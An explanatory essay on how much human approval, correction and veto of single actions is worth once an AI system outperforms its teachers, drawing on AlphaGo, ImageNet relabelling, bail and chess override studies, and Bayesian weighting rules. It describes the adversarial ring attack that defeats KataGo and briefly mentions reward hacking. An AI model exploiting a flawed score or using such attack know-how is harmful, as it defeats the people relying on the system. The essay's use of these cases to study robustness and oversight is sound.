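# How much human approval of single actions is worth once an AI system outperforms its teachers

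## Human guidance on single actions, and what changes when the learner is better

People train and supervise many AI systems by demonstrating, scoring, correcting or stopping single actions. This works well while the people know more about the task than the system does. In several fields they no longer do, which raises the question of what their judgements are still useful for. The best-known example is the board game Go.

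In March 2016 AlphaGo, a Go program built by DeepMind, played a five-game match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally against one of Lee's stones. DeepMind's chief executive recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026) that professional commentators at first thought the move was a mistake. Quartz reported in *It’s not a human move* that some observers suspected a glitch. Lee took more than twelve minutes to reply. Google, DeepMind's owner, reported after the match that AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000.

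Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, traces the 1 in 10,000 figure to a network inside AlphaGo that learned to imitate about 30 million moves by strong players on an online server. The figure therefore predicts how often people would play the move, not whether the move is good. About 325 points on the board were still empty, so a person placing a stone at random would have picked that point about thirty times as often as the network expected a strong player to. Google gave the same 1 in 10,000 for move 78 of the fourth game, which Lee played and which won him that game. A rule against moves that people almost never play would have forbidden both moves.

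The experts came to approve of move 37. Hassabis writes that about a hundred moves later, the stone was exactly where AlphaGo could use it to win. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training systems whose plans people cannot fully follow, gives what is now the usual account, that the move looked like a blunder but players understood it to be brilliant once the game was over. Winning is weak evidence that any one move was good, because a player can win despite a bad move. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) offers better evidence. In the same position, KataGo, a later and stronger program, would have made one exchange of stones first and then played the identical move.

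If a panel of professionals had had to approve each of AlphaGo's moves before it was played, their first reactions suggest they would probably have refused move 37, and AlphaGo would have played its next choice. Studying the position for longer might not have helped. American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016) reports that the program rated itself the likely winner from the middle of the game, while the professionals could not tell who was ahead. Still, the damage would have been modest, because AlphaGo would have lost one good move in a match it won by four games to one.

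The same rule would have done more harm during training. *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* argues that the program must have learned the value of such a move by playing against itself, and would not have learned it if no such move had come up in those games. If professionals had marked down every odd-looking move, the program would have stopped trying them. Nobody would have known that anything was missing, because there would have been no rejected move to review.

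If the panel had waited a hundred moves before giving its verdict, it would have approved. But it would have based that verdict on how the game had gone, so its approval would have added little information beyond the result.

### Demonstrations, ratings, corrections and vetoes

*Action-level guidance* means any human signal about a single action. The *learner* is the AI system in training, and the *teacher* is the person whose judgements are used to train or supervise it. The guidance comes in four forms, which require different things from the teacher.

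| Form | What the teacher does | What the teacher needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Performs an action for the learner to copy | A good action for this situation |
| Rating | Scores an action the learner has taken or proposed | Whether that action is good, on seeing it |
| Correction | Rejects an action and supplies another | That the action is worse than a known alternative |
| Veto | Blocks an action before it takes effect | That the action is bad enough to stop |

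*Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2022) similarly distinguishes evaluative advice, which rates the last action, from informative advice, which recommends an action or warns against one. A yes-or-no rating carries one bit of information. A recommendation among *n* possible actions carries log₂ *n* bits, which is three bits for eight actions and about eight bits for the 250 or so moves open to a Go player at a typical turn. In the paper's trial, ten people rated a learner's actions in a simulated task and ten others recommended actions to it. The recommenders gave more accurate advice, gave more of it and continued for longer.

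That advantage should probably shrink as a task outgrows its teachers, since naming the right action takes knowledge that recognising it does not. Fan (2016), a professional who had played AlphaGo the year before, writes in the commentary *Game 5* that the program's 40th move in its fifth game against Lee "had surpassed our imagination", and that all the experts agreed it was right once they had seen it. They would have rated the move highly even though none of them would have demonstrated it. Experts misjudged move 37 in the second game, at least at first, so their ratings would have been wrong too.

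An *outcome signal* is a score for the final result, such as a won game or a proof that passes a checker, with no judgement of the steps. A game of Go lasts around 150 moves but gives the learner only one such signal, a win or a loss, with no indication of which moves led to it. A teacher's rating comes immediately and applies to a specific action, but unlike an outcome signal, it is limited by the teacher's understanding.

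This depends on the scoring being right. Farquhar and colleagues point out that move 37 was very good only because Go's reward, winning the game, is perfectly specified. Where the score might be faulty, a baffling strategy that scores well could be a new discovery, or it could be *reward hacking*, in which a system exploits a flaw in the score by behaving in ways its designer did not want. They argue that people cannot in general be relied on to tell which.

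### Policies, self-play and ratings of strength

A *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that the learner uses to choose an action in each situation. AlphaGo's policy took the board position as input and assigned a probability to every move.

In *reinforcement learning*, the learner tries actions, and training adjusts its policy towards those that earned more reward. In Go, the natural choice is to reward winning the game.

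*Self-play* is reinforcement learning in which a system learns a game by playing against itself. The opponent improves along with the system, so the system always has an opponent strong enough to challenge it. AlphaGo learned from human moves before it began self-play, and its successors used self-play without the human moves.

An *Elo rating* measures playing strength from the results of games. A player rated *d* points above an opponent should score 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) per game on average, so a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. A chart in *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) shows the version of AlphaGo that played Fan in October 2015 at about 3,100 points and the version that played Lee five months later at about 3,700. With that 600-point lead, the later version should win about 97% of games against the earlier one.

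Go players also have an older measure of the gap in strength between two players, the number of stones the weaker side places before play begins. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, played KataGo with a two-stone head start. Shin had five hours on the clock and the program had 20 seconds a move. 羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, describes how Shin lost the first game after the program's third move upset everything Shin had prepared. 권's *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다* (2026) reports from Seoul that Shin won the next two games and took the series 2–1. The gap between them seems to be roughly two stones under those time limits.

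Both measures describe whole games, so an Elo gap doesn't show which positions the weaker player still judges better. A much stronger player can still misjudge a position, as AlphaGo did on move 79 of the fourth game, right after Lee's famous move.

### Four things a learner can take from one judgement

Dean writes that the commentators on move 37 agreed almost unanimously that no human would play it. This was about as accurate as a prediction can be, but most listeners probably heard it as a judgment that the move was bad, which was wrong. A training process that recorded only a thumbs-down would not have distinguished the prediction from the judgment, and a thumbs-down might also have meant two other things.

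The most obvious thing to learn from a human judgement is **which action works best**. A judgement used this way is a *competence signal*. Its value depends on the teacher being right about what works, so it weakens directly when the learner becomes better at that than the teacher. If the two disagree about 100 moves and the learner's choice is better in 80 of them, always deferring to the teacher gives up 80 better moves to gain 20. Those 20 are worth having only if someone can tell which they are. Disagreement is common even at the top. Shin spends more than ten hours a day studying with AI, yet plays the move an AI program suggests only 37.5% of the time, against an average of 28.5%, according to 羊城晚报. Some of these disagreements will be harmless, since a position often has several moves of about equal merit.

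A judgement can also tell the learner **where to look for good actions**. Because Go is far too large to search completely, AlphaGo used its imitation network to suggest which moves to examine. A teacher can still help in this way long after the learner beats it in every game, because its suggestions only need to include the good moves, not rank them correctly. The network's tiny estimate for move 37 made the move an unlikely candidate but did not rule it out, because the search also tries moves it has so far neglected and a second network scored the positions they led to. But Bignold and colleagues note that if the advice is imperfect, a learner that never tries the actions its adviser warned against may never find the best policy. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) describes a game in which AlphaGo laid six stones along the second line, which leads only to defeat according to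 a Go proverb. Most players would have rejected the idea, but AlphaGo built a winning position from it. Whether a weaker teacher's hints still help depends on how the learner uses them and on whether the good actions are among those the teacher overlooks.

Human approval also carries information about **what other people expect**. This matters little for a program that only has to win at Go, but a great deal for one that has to merge into traffic or write instructions for a nurse. An action that would be best if everybody understood it can be a poor one if the people nearby expect something else. Human judgements remain evidence about these expectations however good the learner becomes, because the learner has to predict human behaviour. A strong learner may well come to predict people better than any single teacher can, but it needs data from people to do so. Those data also become outdated.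 *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016) quotes a Korean professional who said, within a week of the match, that players were rethinking moves they used to consider bad. By the following spring, professionals were playing some of AlphaGo's new moves in tournaments, so a record of human moves from 2015 is a worse guide to what a professional would expect in 2017 than in 2015.

The last kind of guidance concerns **what is wanted or forbidden**. A *value constraint* is a human judgement about which actions or results are unacceptable, however well they work. Go leaves little room for value constraints because its rules define winning, but it leaves some. In the fifth game, AlphaGo made an exchange at move 58 that killed a group of its own stones. Fan calls the choice foolish from the point of view of a human looking for the best move, and adds that the program's estimate of its chance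 of winning had barely changed. AlphaGo maximised its probability of winning, regardless of the margin, whereas KataGo also takes the expected margin into account. A Go program's owner may prefer winning by twenty points to winning by one, but the program can't discover that preference by getting better at Go, so the owner has to state it.

When a learner outperforms its teachers, the part of their value constraints that concerns what people want is unaffected. But a person who vetoes an action is usually also predicting what it will lead to, and that prediction depends on competence. They may forbid a harmless step because they wrongly fear its consequences, or allow a step whose consequences they would have hated. The more a veto depends on foresight, the less reliable it is when the learner predicts consequences better than the person does.

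### Reweight, replace or keep as a limit

The operator of such a system can treat the judgements in three ways. One is to keep using them as competence signals but weight each by how often the teacher is right in that kind of situation compared with the learner. This requires either a learner with *calibrated confidence*, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right, or an outside record of who was right when. Another is to replace the judgements with an outcome signal, where a trustworthy one exists. The third is to keep the judgements as a value constraint and let the learner choose freely among the actions that people accept.

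If people take the last option and forbid whatever they do not understand, the learner loses its best ideas, such as move 37, along with its worst. Farquhar and colleagues openly accept that a learner under their own method would pass up some very good strategies because people could not understand them.

A single system can use human judgment differently for different decisions. A chemistry group could use measurements to decide which molecules work, give its chemists' hunches some weight in deciding which to test first, and still refuse to make certain compounds at all. To do this, the group has to know what its chemists mean when they say no, and which questions the system answers better than they do.

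## Finding out where the learner has passed its teacher

An operator has three ways to find out which questions a system answers better than its teachers. The simplest is to compare their results. Where the two disagree, independent judges can review the case without knowing who gave which answer. The operator can also let people overrule the system in real use and measure whether the results improve. A system can do well on all three tests and still be much worse than its teachers in some kinds of situations.

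### Comparing results

In a game, we can compare the learner with its teacher by counting wins, but this takes many games. If two players are equally strong, each will usually win between 40 and 60 games out of 100, so a 55–45 score is weak evidence that the winner is stronger.

Like an Elo gap, the total also leaves out where each side did well. *Vision transformer*, a web page by researchers who study weaknesses in Go programs, describes three games between professionals and a program built on a different kind of neural network from KataGo's. The program beat Yilun Yang. It lost to Ryan Li after falling behind early in the "flying dagger", a complicated corner opening that had also troubled earlier programs. Li agreed to avoid that opening in a rematch, and the program won. A 2–1 score is almost no evidence about overall strength, but anyone who looked at the games would suspect that the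 program needs help with that opening, and could easily test this by starting more games from it.

Most work doesn't produce a score, so the operator needs an answer key. Sometimes the key comes from measurement, as when biologists compare a predicted protein structure with an experimental one. But often it consists of the teachers' own answers, so the teachers score 100% by definition and the learner loses a point whenever its answer is better than theirs.

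### Re-judging disagreements blind

The operator can have somebody else judge the cases where the learner and teacher disagree. If the operator only wants to know which is better, the judges can ignore the rest. Suppose that out of *N* questions the learner alone is right on *b* and the teacher alone is right on *c*. The learner's accuracy is then higher by (*b* − *c*)/*N*, because the questions that both got right or both got wrong cancel out. If the two are equally good, each is equally likely to be the one who is right on a question that only one of them got right. Out of 100 such questions, a split at least as lopsided as 60–40 would then happen by luck about 6% of the time, and one at least as lopsided as 70–30 less than once in 10,000 times.

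The best-documented case is ImageNet, a photo collection that has long been the standard test of image recognition. Each of its 50,000 test images has one label from a list of 1,000 categories. Its makers labeled the images by searching the internet for pictures of a category and asking people whether each picture showed it. Those people did not compare the label with the alternatives, so they accepted "passenger car" for a picture of a school bus.

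Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, had six image-recognition models propose labels and added the original label as another candidate. They kept the original label without further review where every model agreed with it, which left 24,889 images to check. Five people saw each of these images with up to eight candidate labels side by side and judged whether each label applied. A statistical method combined their answers, giving less weight to raters who seemed to make more errors. The accepted labels included the original label for 90.02% of images and the best single model's top answer for 90.55%. On this evidence, the best model had narrowly passed the human-chosen labels used to train and test it.

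The lead amounts to about 250 images, and the procedure had some biases. Nobody rechecked the roughly 25,000 images on which the models and the original label agreed, so any mistakes they shared went uncorrected. For animals, which the raters often could not tell apart, the original label counted as a sixth vote, which favoured the teacher.

Beyer and colleagues also found that the models had picked up the labellers' habits. Pictures labelled "desktop computer" usually also show a monitor and a keyboard, which are ImageNet categories too. A model that chose at random among the correct labels would match the original label about 30% of the time. One of the best models matched it 71% of the time, so it had learned which of several right answers the labellers tended to give. Agreement with a teacher can therefore make a learner look more skilled than it is.

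More careful judges later reached a different result. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), seven trained annotators relabelled all 50,000 images, with suggestions from several models, and found about 12% of the original labels wrong. On the new labels, the best model they tested, EVA-02, scores 91.38%, while the original labels score about 91.4% by the paper's counts. The judges in 2020 had put the models ahead, but here a newer model only draws level, so when the gap is this small, the result depends on who the judges are.

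In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, the same group (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) ran a test that was closer to blind, using images on which GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, disagreed with the group's new labels. Annotators saw each image with four unattributed answers, which were GPT-4o's, another model's, the original label and the new label. For about half of the disputed images with a single label, they replaced the new label with GPT-4o's answer or added GPT-4o's answer to it. GPT-4o could therefore correct trained people even though it scored 82% overall, against 90% for the best image models. The true share of corrections may be higher, since some annotators may have recognised their own earlier labels and stuck to them.

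Physicists had a similar surprise with *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working without hints but with web search and the ability to run code, got 49 right at an average cost of under $3 each. Its score looked lower at first because the organisers had marked several more of its answers wrong. When they went back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' own solutions, and the corrected solutions agreed with Astra's answer in each of these cases.

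The paper doesn't describe this second look as blind, and the specialists probably knew which solution was theirs. This matters less than it would for photographs, because anyone with the right training can redo a calculation, and people rarely concede an error in their own work without good reason. A larger problem is that the organisers seem to have rechecked only the cases where the answers differed, so a mistake that Astra and a specialist both made would have counted as a success. An operator who wants to know how often the system is right, and not just whether it beats the teacher, should mix some cases where the two agreed into the review.

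Blinding the judges prevents favouritism but doesn't give them knowledge they lack. If the professionals watching AlphaGo's second game had judged move 37 without knowing who played it, they would probably still have called it a mistake. The judges need an advantage that the teacher didn't have. ImageNet's raters could compare labels side by side, and the physicists could use a rival answer to work out where to look for an error. Without such an advantage, the test mostly measures how closely an answer matches what the judges expect.

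### Letting people overrule the learner

A teacher who is worse than the system overall can still help by stepping in at the right moments. Evaluators can test whether this happens by letting people overrule the system and comparing the results with what it would have achieved alone.

Chess has the longest record of this. "Freestyle" chess lets people use any computer help during a game. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, compared 850 performances by freestyle teams with about as many by engines playing alone. The team performances came from eight tournaments between 2005 and 2008, when engines were already stronger than the best human players, and the engine performances came from the same years. He checked all the moves with Stockfish 4, a stronger engine from 2013. Freestyle teams produced 85 of the 100 performances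 that matched Stockfish's choices most often, but they did slightly worse than the engines when he ranked performances by the average size of their errors.

Regan's evidence is indirect. He measured the quality of moves rather than who won, and Stockfish spent less time on each move than the players had. Still, it suggests that people were adding something years after they could no longer beat the engines themselves.

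Correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move and may consult engines, shows how that contribution shrank. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023), winner of the 32nd world championship, describes still being able to win a few years earlier by finding moves that engines undervalued. In one game, the engines of the time recommended castling and staying a pawn ahead, but the opponent could then have set up a blockade and drawn. Edwards instead played a rook move and reached a winning endgame. After engines built on neural networks arrived, Edwards won the title with only two more wins than losses, and one of those wins came from a clerical error. Edwards reports that strong events now regularly end without a single win. In *ELO rating*, a discussion on the chess site Lichess, one poster counts 126 draws and no decisive games in the 33rd championship,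 which began in 2022. The count is unofficial, but it fits Edwards's account.

The humans may well no longer add anything, but the draws don't establish that. Both sides in these games are people with engines, so nobody is playing an engine alone. And if good defence always holds a draw, a slightly better player will draw as well. The test can no longer detect small differences. An organiser could learn more by starting games from unbalanced positions and entering some engines with nobody overruling them.

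Outside chess, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual results. The combinations scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

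That average covers two opposite results. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 where people were better than the AI system, but fell short of the system alone by 0.54 where the system was better. One experiment from the collection used the same set-up for several tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI system was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the two together 69%. At classifying birds, the AI system again scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. In over 95% of the systems they covered, a person made the final decision.

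The experiments varied greatly, and the AI systems in them are now old. Most of the tasks involved choosing from a fixed set of options. In open-ended work such as writing, people and AI together did slightly better than either alone, though that gain could be chance. Still, the main pattern means that the usual safeguard of giving a person the last word tends to reduce accuracy once the learner outperforms that person.

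Even then, a few people may be worth listening to. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies bail judges in a large American city. An algorithm estimates how likely each defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again, and recommends release or detention. The judges often overrule it.

Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, because a lenient judge releases more people and so sees more of them reoffend. If a judge releases 80% of defendants, they ask what would have happened had the algorithm released the 80% it rated safest. A judge who differs from the algorithm only in how many people to release will match its results. Any remaining gap reflects how well the judge predicts behaviour. In the previous section's terms, this separates the judge's value constraints from the judge's competence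 signals.

Nobody knows how the people a judge detained would have behaved if released. But cases reach judges more or less at random, so lenient judges release some of the kinds of people whom strict judges detain. The study uses what happened in those cases to estimate some of the missing outcomes and extrapolates for the rest.

In the study, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Of the judges, 90% did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all judges did no better than if they had picked their overrides at random. The better and weaker judges overruled the algorithm about equally often and in similar-looking cases, so an operator could not have told them apart by counting overrides. The difference seems to come from how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to defendants' mental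 health, drug use and finances, while the weaker ones gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk people after hearing about an unrelated defendant's violent offence.

This kind of test can also mislead, because a person may go along with a system without agreeing with it. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases in which judges received recommendations with cases in which they did not. A recommendation to be lenient raised the number of lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge. For example, a judge who releases someone against advice will take more of the blame if it goes wrong. The operator can avoid this problem by asking for the person's answer before showing them the system's.

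### Better on average, much worse in places

All three tests depend on the situations that happen to come up. Go programs have shown how much this can hide.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, using about 14% of the computing power that had gone into KataGo. The program loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by leading it to form a large ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. KataGo does not detect the threat until too late. In the games it lost this way, it typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

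A Go expert on the team, Kellin Pelrine, learned the trick from the game records. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server without computer help, and also won after giving it a head start of nine stones. The versions and conditions differ from Shin Jin-seo's match, but a person was stronger by more than nine stones in this one kind of position, while the best player in the world was weaker by about two in ordinary play.

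Later versions stayed vulnerable. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked KataGo again after its developer had added hand-picked ring positions to its training. They also tested two other defences. One trained KataGo through nine rounds against ever newer attackers. The other was the program that had played Yang and Li, which used a different network. The table gives the attackers' win rates, including one from the team's web page *Positional adversarial training*. "Visits" measures how much the program searches before each move, and 4,096 visits are enough to make KataGo much stronger than any human.

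| Program under attack | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | Ring | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring, retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring, retrained | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
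| KataGo after nine rounds of defence | Ring, final attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Program with a different network | Ring, retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

More search helps, but slowly. The 2022 version still lost most of its games at ten million visits per move, which can take over an hour on good home hardware. The defences also helped, including against human attackers. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to beat the December 2023 version at 512 visits with one form of the ring attack, though a later form worked at 4,096 visits on the third try. The "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, worked for Pelrine only when the program did very little search.

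Ordinary testing had missed this weakness. Thousands of people had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited it. If a situation comes up once in 10,000 games, a test of 1,000 games has a 90% chance of missing it, but an opponent who knows about it can create it in almost every game. Testers therefore have to search for such cases deliberately. The human judgement worth keeping here is quite simple. Tseng and colleagues note that people can easily teach a novice to defend against the ring, so an ordinary club player watching KataGo could give it a useful warning in these positions, and probably in few others.

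### What the tests should record

An operator who keeps one overall score will sometimes send work to the wrong place. In results from Volkov and colleagues, EfficientNetV2, a model trained on labelled photographs, scores 89% on images with a single correct category, and GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, scores 78%. But on the 284 of those images in which identifying the object requires reading text, GPT-5.4 leads by 87% to 82%. An operator going by the overall score would send those images to EfficientNetV2 too.

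So the record should give accuracy by type of situation, for the learner and the teacher separately, with the number of cases behind each figure. The number of cases matters because a small sample gives only a rough estimate. If a teacher is right in 8 cases out of 10, their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 97%. It is better to start with a few broad types and split a type only when it has enough cases. Where several people judge, the record should also show who made each judgement, because an overall average would hide the skilled tenth of the bail judges.

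Choosing the types is hard. Volkov and colleagues had to revise their written guidelines repeatedly, as annotators kept asking questions such as whether a toy gun counts as a gun. They added categories such as reflections and toy versions, then went back over images they had already finished. Most operators should probably expect to do the same. But they should settle the types before looking at whether the learner or the teacher did better in each, since anyone who divides the results in enough ways will find some group in which the teacher looks better.

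Each entry also needs to record the system's version and settings, and to describe a broader range of situations than the last failure. By May 2023, training on ring positions had made KataGo almost immune to the original attacker, which lost all 50 test games even with KataGo using just 32 visits. Wang and colleagues retrained the attacker, and it won 47% of its games against the same version of KataGo using 4,096 visits, with a slightly different ring.

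## Weighing a human judgement against the learner's own

If an operator knows how often the teacher and the learner are each right in a given kind of situation, they can work out whose answer to use when the two disagree. Training the learner on human judgements is harder, because the learner can pick up the teacher's mistakes along with the advice.

### A rule for two opinions

Suppose a choice has two options, A and B, and each is equally likely to be the better one. The human is right with probability *p* and the learner with probability *q*, and their mistakes are independent. Now suppose the human picks A and the learner picks B. If A is better, the chance of this disagreement is *p*(1 − *q*). If B is better, the chance is (1 − *p*)*q*. The odds in favour of B are therefore *q*/(1 − *q*) divided by *p*/(1 − *p*).

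Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction. Each opinion gets a weight of log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the speaker's accuracy, and the option with more total weight is chosen. With natural logarithms, the weight is 0 for someone who is right half the time, 0.85 for someone who is right 70% of the time, and 2.94 for someone who is right 95% of the time. A human who is right 70% of the time therefore changes the choice only when the learner's calibrated confidence is below 70%.

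Suppose a learner is 95% sure in 80% of situations and 60% sure in the rest, and a human is right 70% of the time in both kinds of situation.

| Whose answer counts | Calculation | Right overall |
|---|---|---|
| The human's, everywhere | 0.70 | 70% |
| The learner's, everywhere | 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.60 | 88% |
| The human's only where the learner is 60% sure | 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 | 90% |

The human is 18 points worse than the learner overall, yet removes one error in six by answering only a fifth of the questions. This gain depends on the rule for when to defer. In the override studies, people decided for themselves when to override, and most judged this poorly.

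Three people who are each right 70% of the time have a combined weight of 2.54, which is too little to outvote a learner that is 95% sure. Four have a combined weight of 3.39, which is enough. A single objection from one of them would not outvote the learner, but it lowers the probability that the learner is right from 95% to 89%. Where mistakes are serious, that drop may justify checking the action again.

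### Shared errors and misplaced confidence

People and AI systems often find the same cases hard. Suppose the human in the example is right 70% of the time overall, but only 55% of the time where the learner is unsure. Deferring to the human in those cases then gives an overall accuracy of 87%, which is worse than ignoring the human. Deferring helps only if the human is right more than 60% of the time in those cases, because that is the learner's own accuracy there. This is another reason to record accuracy by type of situation.

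Even if the human is right in 70% of the unsure cases, the human and the learner may make the same mistakes. Shared mistakes make their agreement weaker evidence, but when they disagree, the one who is right more often is still the better bet. If their errors are independent, an answer they agree on in an unsure case is right 78% of the time. If the human is right whenever the learner is, and also in another 10% of cases, the figure is only 67%. Likewise, four people who always make the same mistakes provide no more evidence than one. The working paper *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* models a decision-maker who neglects such overlap and so treats shared evidence as independent confirmation.

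Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, compared the judgements of 145 people and five image-recognition networks. Both sorted 1,200 photographs of things such as bears and ovens, each distorted to four degrees, into 16 categories. The people also rated their confidence as low, medium or high. The correlation between two judges' scores, which is 1 when the scores rise and fall together, was about 0.7 for pairs of people and 0.65 to 0.75 for pairs of networks, but only about 0.4 for a person and a network.

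In the statistical model of Steyvers and colleagues, each judge tends to score the correct label higher than the others, with some noise. Suppose the person's signal is *h* times as strong as the network's, and their noise is equally large and has correlation *ρ*. Their formula implies that adding the person raises the square of the signal's strength by a fraction (*h* − *ρ*)²/(1 − *ρ*²). A person with half the network's signal adds 25% if the noise is independent, but only about 1% if the correlation is 0.4. A second network as good as the first, with a correlation of 0.7, would add 18%. To add more than that at a correlation of 0.4, a person needs nearly 80% of the network's signal.

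This fits the observation that pairing a person with a network beat pairing two people or two networks, but only where the person and the network were about equally accurate. A person's second opinion may therefore stop being useful well before their accuracy falls to the level of guessing.

Confidence ratings helped too. On the most distorted pictures, combining a person's label with a network's gave 64% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 75% when the method also used the person's and the network's confidence and corrected for the categories each tended to mix up. The networks' confidence mattered more than the people's, partly because each network scored all 16 categories while each person rated only the one they chose.

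*Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) gives two conditions for a team to beat its members: they make different errors, and each tends to be more accurate when more confident. The 70% rule needs a stricter condition because it compares the learner's stated confidence with a fixed number. Suppose the learner in the example reports 75% confidence in the cases where it is right 60% of the time. The rule then never defers, and accuracy stays at 88%. If the learner instead reports 65% in the cases where it is right 95% of the time, the rule always defers, and accuracy falls to 70%. Either way, the learner is still more confident where it is more accurate. Underconfidence here loses ten times as much accuracy as overconfidence. The operator can correct either problem by grouping past cases by stated confidence and using each group's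 actual accuracy instead.

A learner can also become confident in a poor policy because it has followed it for so long that its estimates have stopped changing. Ilhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana (2020), in *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty*, point out that if the teacher is absent early in training, a learner that asks for help only when unsure may settle on such a policy and then ignore the teacher. They instead have the learner ask when it has had little advice about similar situations, regardless of what it has learned by itself. In small video games, this did about as well as the best existing methods, and clearly better where those methods tend to fail.

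### Learning from ratings and corrections

So far the human has helped to make a decision. The same arithmetic can help to train the learner, so that it needs less help later. In *policy shaping*, a person watches the learner and marks its actions "right" or "wrong", and the learner uses each mark as evidence about which action is best. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, start from *C*, the probability that a mark is correct. If an action has received Δ more "right" marks than "wrong" ones, the probability that it is a good action is

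*C*^Δ / (*C*^Δ + (1 − *C*)^Δ).

Each mark adds or subtracts log(*C*/(1 − *C*)), the weight from the rule for two opinions. When *C* is 0.8, a lead of one mark gives 80%, a lead of two gives 94% and a lead of three gives 98%. If *C* is 0.5, the marks carry no information, so the result stays at 50%.

The learner estimates from its own rewards how likely each action is to be best. It multiplies that estimate by the probability from the marks, rescales the products to add up to one, and uses the results to choose an action. If only one action can be best, a version of the formula also counts the marks on the other actions. Early in training, the learner's own estimates are nearly equal, so the marks determine its choice. Once the learner's experience puts the chance that one of two actions is best at 99%, a single mark for the other, with *C* at 0.7, raises that other action's chance from 1%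 to only about 2%. The person's influence therefore fades without a set schedule, starting where the learner has learned most.

Griffith and colleagues tested this with a simulated teacher in tiny versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger. On their scale, zero means no better than learning without a teacher. When the teacher marked every action correctly, policy shaping scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, while the best rival method scored 0.58 and 0.16. When the teacher marked only a tenth of the actions, again correctly, policy shaping scored about zero in Pac-Man and the three rivals scored between −0.33 and −2.87, so even perfect advice can do harm if the learner gives it the wrong weight.

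The method needs an estimate of *C*. When the true value was 0.8, an estimate of 0.55 wasted nearly all the advice. An estimate of 1.0 sped up learning in these games, but it is risky in general because a single mistaken "wrong" then gives an action a probability of zero, which no later experience can raise.

The formula has a bigger problem when the learner has surpassed the teacher. It assumes that the teacher knows the right answer and sometimes slips in communicating it. Repeated marks average out those slips, but they don't average out a misconception. If ten professionals had marked AlphaGo's move 37 "wrong" and the learner had taken *C* to be 0.8 each time, the formula would have put the chance that it was a good move at about one in a million. An operator should probably count marks that rest on the same belief as one mark.

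Some methods adjust the weight given to advice according to how often the learner and the adviser agree. Lin, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Explore, Exploit or Listen*, trained a learner to find objects in a copy of Minecraft, with a simulated adviser. A separate component chose between the learner's action and the adviser's. It favoured the adviser when the learner's predictions had been poor, and gave the adviser less weight after a run of disagreements. This protects the learner from an unreliable adviser, but a good adviser also disagrees often with a learner that is still bad at the task. With a perfect adviser, the agreement check slightly slowed learning.

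A correction does more than a mark because it replaces the learner's action. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Feedback in a Human-Robot Environment* (Moreira, Rivas and colleagues, 2020) used corrections to train a simulated robot arm to sort objects by colour and shape. The arm took 900 random actions, then 100 chosen by an adviser, and then learned by itself. The advised arm mastered the task sooner and made fewer mistakes than an arm without advice, whether the adviser was a person or a program that had already learned the task.

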